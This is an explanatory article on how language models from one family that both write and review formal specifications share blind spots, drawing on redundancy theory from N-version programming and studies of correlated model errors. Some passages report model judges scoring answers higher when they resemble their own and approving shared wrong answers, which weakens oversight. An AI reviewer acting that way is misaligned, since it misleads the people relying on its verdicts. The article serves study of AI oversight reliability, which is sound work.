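# Correlated blind spots when one model family both writes and critiques a formal specification

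## What can be wrong with a formal specification that passes every check?

A formal specification states what a system must do in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers use specifications to prove that a program behaves correctly on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Writing specifications takes time and uncommon skill, and language models now do a growing share of it. One model drafts the specification and another, often from the same developer, reviews it for mistakes. This is cheap and fast, but two models with similar training may misunderstand the same thing, in which case the reviewer approves the error.

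A requirement states in ordinary language what a program should do, such as "sort this list" or "move this sum from one account to another". The formal specification is written from the requirement. It usually has a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each of them. Once the code is written, a program called a verifier proves or disproves that the code meets the specification. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus is a verifier for Rust, and Lean is a proof assistant that checks proofs about programs and in pure mathematics.

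A verifier takes the specification and the code as inputs, but not the requirement, so it cannot establish that the specification is faithful, meaning that it says what the requirement asks for. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification, which is checking whether the team is building the product right, from validation, which is checking whether it is building the right product. A successful proof settles only the question of verification.

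In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with results from one of its models, many of them with Lean code attached. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 38 of the 290 results with Lean code came with files that do not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that every file stated the main theorem, but a reader who sees only that "the proof is checked" could easily be mistaken about which theorem was checked.

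### Two specifications that verify

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for comparing specifications with requirements, illustrates the gap between the two with a sorting program. The requirement is to sort a list, but the specification says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof succeeds, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. The specification also needs a clause about the list's contents, which is easy to get wrong. If the clause requires only that the input and output contain the same values, a program may turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The clause must require each value to occur the same number of times in both lists.

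The same paper has a Dafny contract (a method's precondition and postcondition) with an error that is harder to spot. The requirement is for a method that removes the first element of an array and returns the rest.

```
method remove_front(a: array<int>) returns (c: array<int>)  // array a goes in, array c comes out
  requires a.Length > 0                                     // precondition: a is not empty
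  ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]                       // postcondition: the contents of c
```

The top line gives the name and the types. The `requires` line sensibly limits the contract to non-empty arrays, because an empty array has no first element to remove. The `ensures` line is wrong. In Dafny, `a[i..j]` means the elements of `a` from position i up to, but not including, position j, counting from zero, and `c[..]` means the whole of `c`. So `a[0..a.Length - 1]` contains every element except the last. For the array 7, 8, 9, the result under this contract is 7, 8, but the correct result under the requirement is 8, 9. The correct slice is `a[1..]`.

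A body that copies everything except the last element satisfies this contract, and Dafny reports success. A test would also miss the error if its array had only one element or if all the elements were equal, because dropping the last element would then give the same result as dropping the first. The Dafny collection that Amster and colleagues use holds 182 pairs in which the requirement and contract disagree, and all 182 verify. The collection's makers required every defect to verify, so the count is evidence only that such errors are easy to construct, not of how often authors make them.

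### The ways a specification goes wrong

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines a specification as faithful when S = R, where R is the set of input-output pairs that the requirement allows and S is the set that the specification allows. If S contains a pair that is not in R, the specification is too weak, and a verifier may certify a wrong program. If R contains a pair that is not in S, the specification is too strong, and a correct program may fail to verify. The `remove_front` contract is both too weak and too strong, since it allows 7, 8 and excludes 8, 9.

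Their running example is a search that takes a sorted array and a number k and returns the leftmost position of k, or −1 if k does not occur. A postcondition that requires only that the element at the returned position equal k is too weak. For the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, it accepts position 3, although the leftmost 20 is at position 1. A postcondition that requires k to be found is too strong, because it rejects the correct answer −1 when k is 24.

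An overly strict precondition weakens the verifier's guarantee, which covers only the inputs that the precondition admits. For example, a precondition that admits only strictly increasing arrays excludes valid inputs with repeated values, so a program that fails on an array with repeated 20s can still pass verification.

A specification can have the right structure but a wrong constant or boundary, as in `remove_front`. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies errors in formal mathematical statements, includes sums and products with shifted ranges. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* that a specification in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, can compile but describe the wrong behaviour because a quantifier bound is incorrect.

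Perhaps the most common failure is a missing condition. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had a model translate the rules for a bank transfer into Z, an older specification notation. The contract named a source user and a source account but did not require the user to own the account, so it allowed transfers from other people's accounts. Farchi found this gap by reading the contract. A sound proof that transfers leave the total amount of money unchanged could not reveal it, because the total stays the same whoever owns the account.

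A specification is vacuous when it holds only because its assumptions can never all be true. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* give a Lean version of the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd, with the assumption "p is greater than 2" replaced by "p equals 4". Since 4 is not prime, the assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepts the proof that p is odd.

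In the last kind of error, the specification accurately formalizes a misreading of the requirement. Suppose a requirement asks for the median of a list, and the author takes that to mean the midpoint between the smallest and largest values. For the list 1, 2, 9, the median is 2 but the midpoint is 5. The specification may define the midpoint completely and consistently, with correct bounds, but the requirement asked for the median.

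Some of these errors begin as mistakes in using the formal language. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a formula that looks right on paper can compute something different. Such mistakes still make the specification too weak, too strong or vacuous.

### What a proof, a test or a reader can expose

| Error | Proof that the code meets the specification | Test with a known answer | Careful reader |
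|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Seldom fails: right and wrong programs both verify | Exposes it if the test offers a wrong output, which the specification then accepts | Can find it by looking for a program that cheats |
| Too strong | Often fails, because correct code does not verify | Exposes it with a correct output that the specification rejects | Can find it by trying valid cases |
| Wrong constant or boundary | Fails if the code follows the requirement, succeeds if the code follows the specification | Exposes it on inputs where the two constants give different answers | Can find it by working an example, and easily skims over it |
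| Missing condition | Seldom fails | Exposes it only with a case that breaks the missing condition | Can find it by going through the requirement clause by clause |
| Vacuous | Succeeds, often suspiciously fast | Exposes it with almost any ordinary case | Can find it by asking whether the assumptions can hold together |
| Misread requirement | Succeeds | Exposes it if the expected answers come from a different reading | Finds it only by reading the requirement differently from the author |

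*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. Using three model-based systems, each run on the whole benchmark, the audit found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 entries. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Attempts to prove code correct exposed only about half of the faulty entries. For most of the others, the systems could see the faulty specification while writing the program, so they wrote one that met it and proved that it did. Errors that weakened the specification were the most likely to be missed. The system built on Claude Opus 4.6 certified a program for 13 of the 17 entries with such errors, compared with 21 of the other 64.

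Better models do not close this gap by themselves. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied annotations for C programs and found that stronger models wrote more specifications that the checking tool accepted, but agreement with the requirements did not improve as much.

Tests do better if they include deliberately wrong answers and invalid inputs. Correct answers alone cannot expose a specification that is too weak, because such a specification accepts them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used both in *AuXSpec* when they trained models to write Lean specifications for programming problems. Two experts still found errors in ten of the 100 passing specifications they read. In all ten, the author model had left out a restriction on the input, such as a range of permitted values, and randomly drawn inputs had rarely come near the boundary where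 the omission mattered.

Human reviewers also miss errors. For 300 of their problems, Wang and colleagues compared the errors a human reviewer found with those a proof exposed. Each specification had a declarative form and an executable form, and the proof had to show that the two agree. Of the 14 specification errors, the reviewer alone found nine, which the proof missed because both forms contained the same misunderstanding. Both methods caught three, and the proof alone caught two. One of those two was a clause of the form "for all i, i < n → A ↔ B". A person reads it as "whenever i is below n, A and B are equivalent", but Lean parses it as (i < n → A) ↔ B, so the specification rejects every output.

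Machines are good at finding slips of notation, and people make a lot of them. In the CLEVER audit, 48 of the 80 faulty human-written specifications had errors caused by traps in the Lean language. The specifications that Claude wrote for the same problems had few such slips. Their errors were mostly missing constraints and wrong meanings, and to find those, a person or a model has to compare the specification with the requirement.

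### Draft, critique, revise

In the usual pipeline, a model does that comparison. An author model reads the requirement and drafts a specification. Mechanical checks then test whether the draft compiles and passes any existing tests. Next, a reviewer model reads the requirement and the draft and either approves or lists objections. This reviewer is a model judge, which is a language model asked for a verdict or a score. The author model revises the draft in response to the objections, and the loop repeats until the reviewer approves or a limit on rounds is reached. People or models write and verify code only after the loop ends.

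Wang and colleagues built a full-scale system of this kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro plans the specification in prose, Kimi-K3 writes it in Lean, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges, among other things, whether the postcondition captures the requirement. Compiler errors, failed tests and the judge's objections go back to Kimi-K3 for up to 18 rounds. Only 34.8% of the problems passed every stage on the first attempt, but the pipeline eventually accepted 3,037 of 3,109.

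The write-and-critique loop ends when the reviewer has no objections left, so any errors in the accepted draft are ones the reviewer missed. Judging an unfaithful specification to be faithful is a false acceptance. Objecting to a faithful draft usually adds a round of revision, but a falsely accepted specification goes on to the verifier, which cannot catch the mistake, and comes out with a proof attached.

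False acceptances would be a modest problem if they fell at random. A correlated blind spot is an error that a reviewer misses more often than its general miss rate predicts, because it shares the author's misconception. For example, a reviewer might miss one error in ten overall, but five in ten of the errors that the author model tends to make. In the case of the misread median, a reviewer that also takes "median" to mean the midpoint could conclude that the specification matches the requirement and approve it. An error that every reviewer misses because the notation is confusing, whatever the reviewer's training, is hard to detect but is not a correlated blind spot.

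Whether a reviewer shares the author's misconceptions depends on what else they share. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. "The same family reviews its own work" can describe three different set-ups.

In the closest arrangement, the model critiques the draft in the same session in which it wrote it. Its context then contains the draft, the reasoning that led to it, and the reading of the requirement on which both rest. If that reading was wrong, the model judges the draft partly on the basis of the same misreading.

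A fresh session clears the conversation history but uses the same model. Sosso and colleagues used a new instance for each task, so the instance that examined a specification had not written it. In the first run, new instances of Claude found fault with Claude's own specification in 10 of 161 cases. However, these instances could compare it with CLEVER's reference specification, while an ordinary reviewer has only the requirement.

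The loosest arrangement pairs siblings, which are different models from one developer, typically a large one and a small one. Wang and colleagues use the siblings DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one to plan the specification and the other to judge it, while Kimi-K3, a model from another company, writes it in Lean. A misreading in the plan could carry over into the Lean text, and the judge may be disposed to read the problem the same way. Siblings have different weights and often different abilities, but they may have learned from much the same text. Developers rarely publish how much training text two siblings share, so outsiders can judge the overlap only by comparing the models' mistakes.

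## How much protection is lost when the reviewer shares the author's mistakes?

A reviewer helps when it gets right what the author got wrong. Review could catch every misreading if the two models never misread the same requirement, and none if they always did. Most pairs share some misreadings but not all. Engineers who build redundant software for aircraft and nuclear plants have studied this partial overlap since the 1970s, and their mathematics applies to specifications with little change. Their experiments concern programs, so they are only indirect evidence about specifications.

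### From correlation to accepted errors

Let a be the share of requirements that the author model misreads and b the share that the reviewer model misreads. If the misreadings are independent, the share that both models misread is ab. Otherwise, that share also depends on φ (phi), the correlation between their misreadings. Each model gets a 1 for every requirement it misreads and a 0 for every one it reads correctly, and φ is the correlation between the two lists of scores. It is 1 when the models misread exactly the same requirements, 0 when their misreadings are independent, and negative when one tends to be right where the other is wrong.

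A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. For scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is P(both misread) − ab, and the standard deviations are √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Rearranging gives:

P(both misread) = ab + φ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose each model misreads one requirement in ten. Then ab is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09.

| φ | Both misread | Share of the author's misreadings that the reviewer repeats |
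|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.34 | 4.1% | 41% |
| 0.53 | 5.8% | 58% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The next section describes the language-model study that produced the two middle values of φ. Without a reviewer, 10% of the specifications would be unfaithful. An independent reviewer would cut that to 1%, but an equally accurate reviewer with φ = 0.53 would leave 5.8% unfaithful. Compared with independence, negative correlation could lower the rate in this example by at most one percentage point, to zero, while positive correlation could raise it by as many as nine.

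Treating these joint misreadings as false acceptances assumes that the reviewer accepts a wrong specification exactly when it misreads the same requirement in the same way as the author. Real reviewers depart from this in both directions. A reviewer that understands the requirement correctly may still overlook a slice that stops one element early, so more errors get through than the formula predicts. Two models can also misread a requirement differently. If the author takes "median" to mean the midpoint and the reviewer takes it to mean the average, the reviewer will probably object, though for a bad reason. The formula also leaves out faithful specifications that the reviewer rejects.

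### Why separate authors fail on the same items

In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The programs then run in parallel, and a majority vote decides the output. This would be very reliable if the programs failed independently, but Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that they generally will not, even if the teams work in complete isolation.

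Their argument starts from the population of all authors who might have done the job. Let θ(x) be the chance that an author drawn at random from this population fails on item x. An item is an input in their setting and a requirement in the case of specifications. Two authors drawn separately both fail on a given item with probability θ(x)², because for that item their failures are independent. For an item picked at random, the chance is the average of θ(x)² over all items, and by the definition of variance:

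P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both authors fail on an item if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across items, which is never negative. On average, two authors from one population therefore never do better than two who fail independently, and they do equally well only if all items are equally hard.

Suppose θ, the chance that an author fails on a given item, is 0.01 for 90% of the items and 0.5 for the other 10%. The average failure rate is then 5.9%, so if two authors' failures were independent, both would fail on 0.35% of items. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times as much. If the first author fails, the item has an 85% chance of being one of the hard ones, and the second author's chance of failing rises from 5.9% to 43%.

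In this example φ is Var(θ) divided by E[θ](1 − E[θ]), or 0.39. Uneven difficulty alone can produce a correlation as large as those measured between language models, so a high φ does not by itself prove that two models learned the same misconception. This matters when choosing a reviewer, because one with different training will still struggle with a requirement that is hard for everyone. But if one family learned something false, θ may be close to 1 for that family on requirements that other readers find easy.

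Two fresh sessions of the same model are two draws from one population, so Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to them directly. A review in the same session as the draft can be worse, because the shared context may keep drafting and reviewing errors from being independent even on a single item.

Low error rates do not guarantee independent errors. In one illustration by Eckhardt and Lee, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty between inputs, it takes 17.

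Adding voters can make the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of a population gets an item wrong, a randomly chosen member is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% of the time, and a majority of five 68% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how best to allocate computing to generating and checking answers, also warns that when model judges share blind spots, using more of them can make acceptance of a wrong answer more likely.

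### A reviewer with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to authors from two populations, such as teams using different methods. Each population has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance of joint failure becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the items that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, A and B fail together less often than two independent authors would.

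As in the earlier example, 10% of items are hard for the author, which fails on half of them and on 1% of the rest. Each row below pairs the author with a different reviewer to show how much the choice of reviewer can matter.

| Reviewer | Reviewer's own error rate | Both err |
|---|---|---|
| From the same population as the author | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| Same error rates, but only half of its hard items are hard for the author | 5.9% | 1.3% |
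| Same error rates, with none of its hard items hard for the author | 5.9% | 0.11% |
| Errs on 10% of items of every kind | 10% | 0.59% |
| Errs on 80% of a different tenth of the items, on 60% of the author's hard items and on 1% of the rest | 14.8% | 3.1% |

The reviewer with a uniform 10% error rate is less accurate than the author's twin, yet it lets through less than a quarter as many errors. The last reviewer lets through more errors than the twin because it does poorly on the items the author finds hard. It looks like a diverse partner because it does even worse on the items the author finds easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes both possibilities for software teams. A buyer of reviews therefore needs to know how often a reviewer misses this particular author's errors, which can't be determined from the reviewer's overall accuracy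 or the name of its developer.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance between the difficulty functions in a real application. They report a positive correlation in one experiment with independently written programs, and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, a setup they call rather contrived. A positive covariance can still be smaller than the variance within a single population, so a different reviewer may help even if its mistakes are far from independent of the author's.

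The same algebra covers fault-finding, which is closer to what a reviewer does. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) define θ(i) as the chance that a procedure misses fault i, so we no longer need to assume that a reviewer misses an error only by misreading the requirement. Applying one procedure twice never does better on average than independence would predict, because a fault that survives the first pass is probably one the procedure tends to miss. Two different procedures can do better than independence if each is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and colleagues consider this more plausible for fault-finding than for writing programs, since procedures such as testing and static analysis may target different faults.

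Suppose a system fails only if all five of its members fail, and three equally good methods, A, B and C, are available for producing them. Other things being equal, the system is less likely to fail if the methods are divided AABBC than if they are divided AAABC. No such rule holds for majority votes of three, where a mixture of methods can do worse than a single method.

### Asking the same reviewer again

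An easier alternative to using a different reviewer is to ask the same one several times and accept the specification only if it approves every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes how much this repetition can achieve. The false-acceptance rate varies by error. Some errors rarely get past a check, while others nearly always do. The first check mostly removes the errors that are easy to catch, so the later checks are left with errors the reviewer has already missed.

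In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong at the start. A single check accepts 30% of the wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those accepted, if checks were independent | With correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

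Repeated checks can't remove errors that the reviewer is never able to see. Suppose 10% of drafts are unfaithful and the reviewer is blind to a fifth of those. However many times it checks, about 2.2% of the specifications it accepts will still be unfaithful. If the reviewer also sometimes rejects faithful drafts, many checks can increase that share, because they may eliminate faithful drafts faster than the remaining unfaithful ones. These are mathematical results, which Han tested only on synthetic data.

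Two verdicts on each known error are enough to estimate the correlation. The errors must come from the author model, because a reviewer may catch errors that were planted or taken from elsewhere but miss many of those its own family makes. The estimate also goes out of date. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that stronger generators more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed set of checks, and recommends remeasuring the checker's error rates whenever the generator changes.

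### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program, which reads simulated radar echoes, evaluates 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from what Knight and Leveson call a specification, but it was in English and so corresponds to a requirement. A student who misread it made the same kind of mistake as a model that misreads a requirement.

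The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each received 15 worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests, comparing 241 results per test with those of a reference program. They counted any difference or crash as a failure.

Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on two of the tests. Programs from different universities also shared faults. For example, one Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times.

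One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle they form at one of the points is 0 degrees if that point lies at an end and 180 degrees if it lies in the middle. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and find no common fault they can attribute to the document.

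Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application and showed only that N-version programming is less reliable than the independence assumption implies, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption at the tiny failure rates life-critical systems require. Specification reviewers are easier to test, because a few hundred known errors are enough to reveal a miss rate of several per cent.

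### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original document to coding agents, systems in which a language model writes and runs code by itself. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, each of which produced one program. Forty-eight programs passed the same kind of 200-test screening. Of the other 21, twelve failed to produce the required file, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

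On a million tests, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed on each of 429 tests, compared with 115 such tests expected if the programs failed independently. That comparison understates the overlap because it counts each test once, however many programs failed on it. The published counts imply that 18 programs, from several different agent systems, all fail on the same 419 inputs.

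| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one test | 8 | 18 |
| Chance that a second program shares a failure | 1.8% | 15% |

The last row is the closest to a reviewer's situation. It gives the chance, calculated from the published failure counts, that a second program picked at random also fails on an input where the first has failed. If failures were independent, this chance would be below 0.1% in both experiments. The coding agents wrote more reliable programs than the students, but when one of their programs failed, another was much more likely to fail on the same input than among the students' programs. That difference should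 not carry too much weight, since the 15% comes almost entirely from a single mistake.

The mistake turned up in two of the conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, and two hundred random tests did not catch the mistake. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, whereas the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake rejects them.

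Two other conditions are ambiguous because the document doesn't say which of two angles a program should compare with a threshold. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs must use a comparison with limited tolerance, so the two choices give different answers very close to the threshold. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the document. This seems too strong for the largest group, because the question about circles is hard to compute but clear in meaning. The distinction matters for review because rewording a requirement can remove an ambiguity but won't help two models that share the same wrong idea about geometry.

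Changing the programming language made little difference. There are 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which a correlation exists, and in 81 of them, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This result gives little reason to expect that writing a specification in Dafny and reviewing a version in Lean would make the two models independent.

### What redundancy still buys

Voting can still reduce failures when programs' errors are correlated. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 groups of three from their 48 programs and let each group vote. Mean failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. For the 1986 programs, Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably worse than some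 single programs.

About 31% of the groups in the 2026 average contain at least two of the 18 programs that share the circle mistake, and each of these groups still fails on all 419 inputs. Nearly all the other groups never fail. Much of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting one bad program, which accounts for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the mean for single programs would be about 173. Voting removed the errors that programs made alone but left the shared mistake wherever the programs that made it had a majority.

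A broader study supports this. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A vote of three raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 90%, which is 43% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Voting achieved 27% of the possible gain when all three programs came from one model and 44% when they came from different models. Varying the prompt made hardly any difference. The problems are stated precisely, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the shared failures. The study left out the largest frontier models.

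The most reliable pair of models reached 97%, while its better member, GPT-OSS, reached 98% alone, so diversity did not make up for the weaker partner. But a vote can overrule the strongest member, and a reviewer that only raises objections does not replace the author's answer, so this comparison puts mixed teams at a greater disadvantage than a review would.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Many of these programs would look diverse in a correlation computed from test results, but a reviewer that made the same error might approve almost any of them.

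## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

The formulas in the previous section depend on how much two models' mistakes overlap. Researchers estimate this overlap by giving many models the same questions and comparing what they get wrong. Most of the studies below use multiple-choice questions, judging tasks or numerical estimates, and one uses code. None uses formal specifications, so they are only indirect evidence about specification review.

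### Measuring shared mistakes

The simplest measure of whether two models make the same mistakes is how often they give the same answer, but accurate models agree mostly because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with independent errors still agree on at least 81% of questions if each has 90% accuracy, and on at least 25% if each has 50% accuracy.

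Other measures separate shared mistakes from shared correct answers. Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions. Each model gets ten wrong, including four that both miss, and they choose the same wrong option on three of those four.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (84 both right + 3 same wrong option) / 100 | 87% | 81% |
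| Agreement when both are wrong | 3 / 4 | 75% | 33% |
| Correlation of errors, φ | (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | (0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) | 0.30 | 0 |

The correlation φ depends only on which questions each model gets wrong, so two models can have a high φ and still give different wrong answers. Measuring how often two models agree when both are wrong ignores how often they fail together. Chance-adjusted agreement takes both into account. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a shared mistake counts for more when both models give the wrong answer a high probability.

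If one of these models reviewed the other's answers, it would repeat three of the author's ten mistakes. If the models made errors independently and picked their wrong options at random, it would repeat about one mistake in 30.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

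Random choice is a weak baseline for shared mistakes because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses a stricter baseline that keeps each model's own distribution of wrong answers. In a small comparison on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers with two smaller Claude models than that baseline would produce, but not clearly more with a larger one.

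In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, some released in 2026, on ten benchmarks. To set a baseline for each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question cluster on the same option. Pairs still shared more mistakes than the baseline predicted, by roughly 14% of the largest possible excess. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so part of the excess may come from questions that are hard for every model.

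The overlap can be much larger in a specialized field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

### Better models, more similar errors

Kim and colleagues also examined which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer added about seven percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added about eight. On HELM, where the architecture is often secret, sharing a developer added only two.

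More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. On HuggingFace, the difference was five points. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this pattern. When the key is wrong, good models tend to give the same correct answer and get marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors as real mistakes become rarer.

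Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than those that write specifications today. If the trend has continued, current models share a larger proportion of their mistakes but make fewer of them. For example, if each model's rate of misreading requirements falls from 10% to 2% while φ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the reviewer repeats 61% of the author's misreadings instead of 46%. But the share of requirements that both models misread, and that review therefore misses, falls from 4.6% to 1.2%.

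Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. They also tested how similarity affects judging. Nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions, relying on their own knowledge because they had no answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, and this relationship remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

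A judge that would give the same wrong answer itself will probably approve it, which would explain this result. Kim and colleagues isolated that mechanism by using one model's answers as the key for grading all the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same developer, because the key contained some of the same errors. It also lowered the scores of stronger models, because some of their correct answers were marked wrong. A specification reviewer that misreads the requirement could likewise object to a correct draft.

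### How many opinions is a panel worth?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

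If k judges have an average pairwise error correlation of φ̄, the effective number of votes is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to less than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the majority did worse than the best judge.

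All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. About one in eleven unanimous verdicts (9.1%) was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering did not reduce the average correlation, which rose to 0.456.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, roughly twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people because they also supplied the answer key, so a misconception held by most people would count as the right answer rather than as a shared error, as it would for the models. The human panels were also simulated by drawing ten of the 100 available labels for each item, so the estimate doesn't track any one person's errors across items.

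Ambiguous sentences do not fully explain the models' result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

A unanimous verdict may be more reliable when the question has a clear factual answer. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) had seven models from different developers judge whether product descriptions supported claims about attributes such as colour or material. Each model was given three prompts, making 21 judges that together were worth about 2.6 independent votes. An expert checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. All 100 verdicts also matched the intended labels from the program that generated the data, so they had support beyond the judges' votes.

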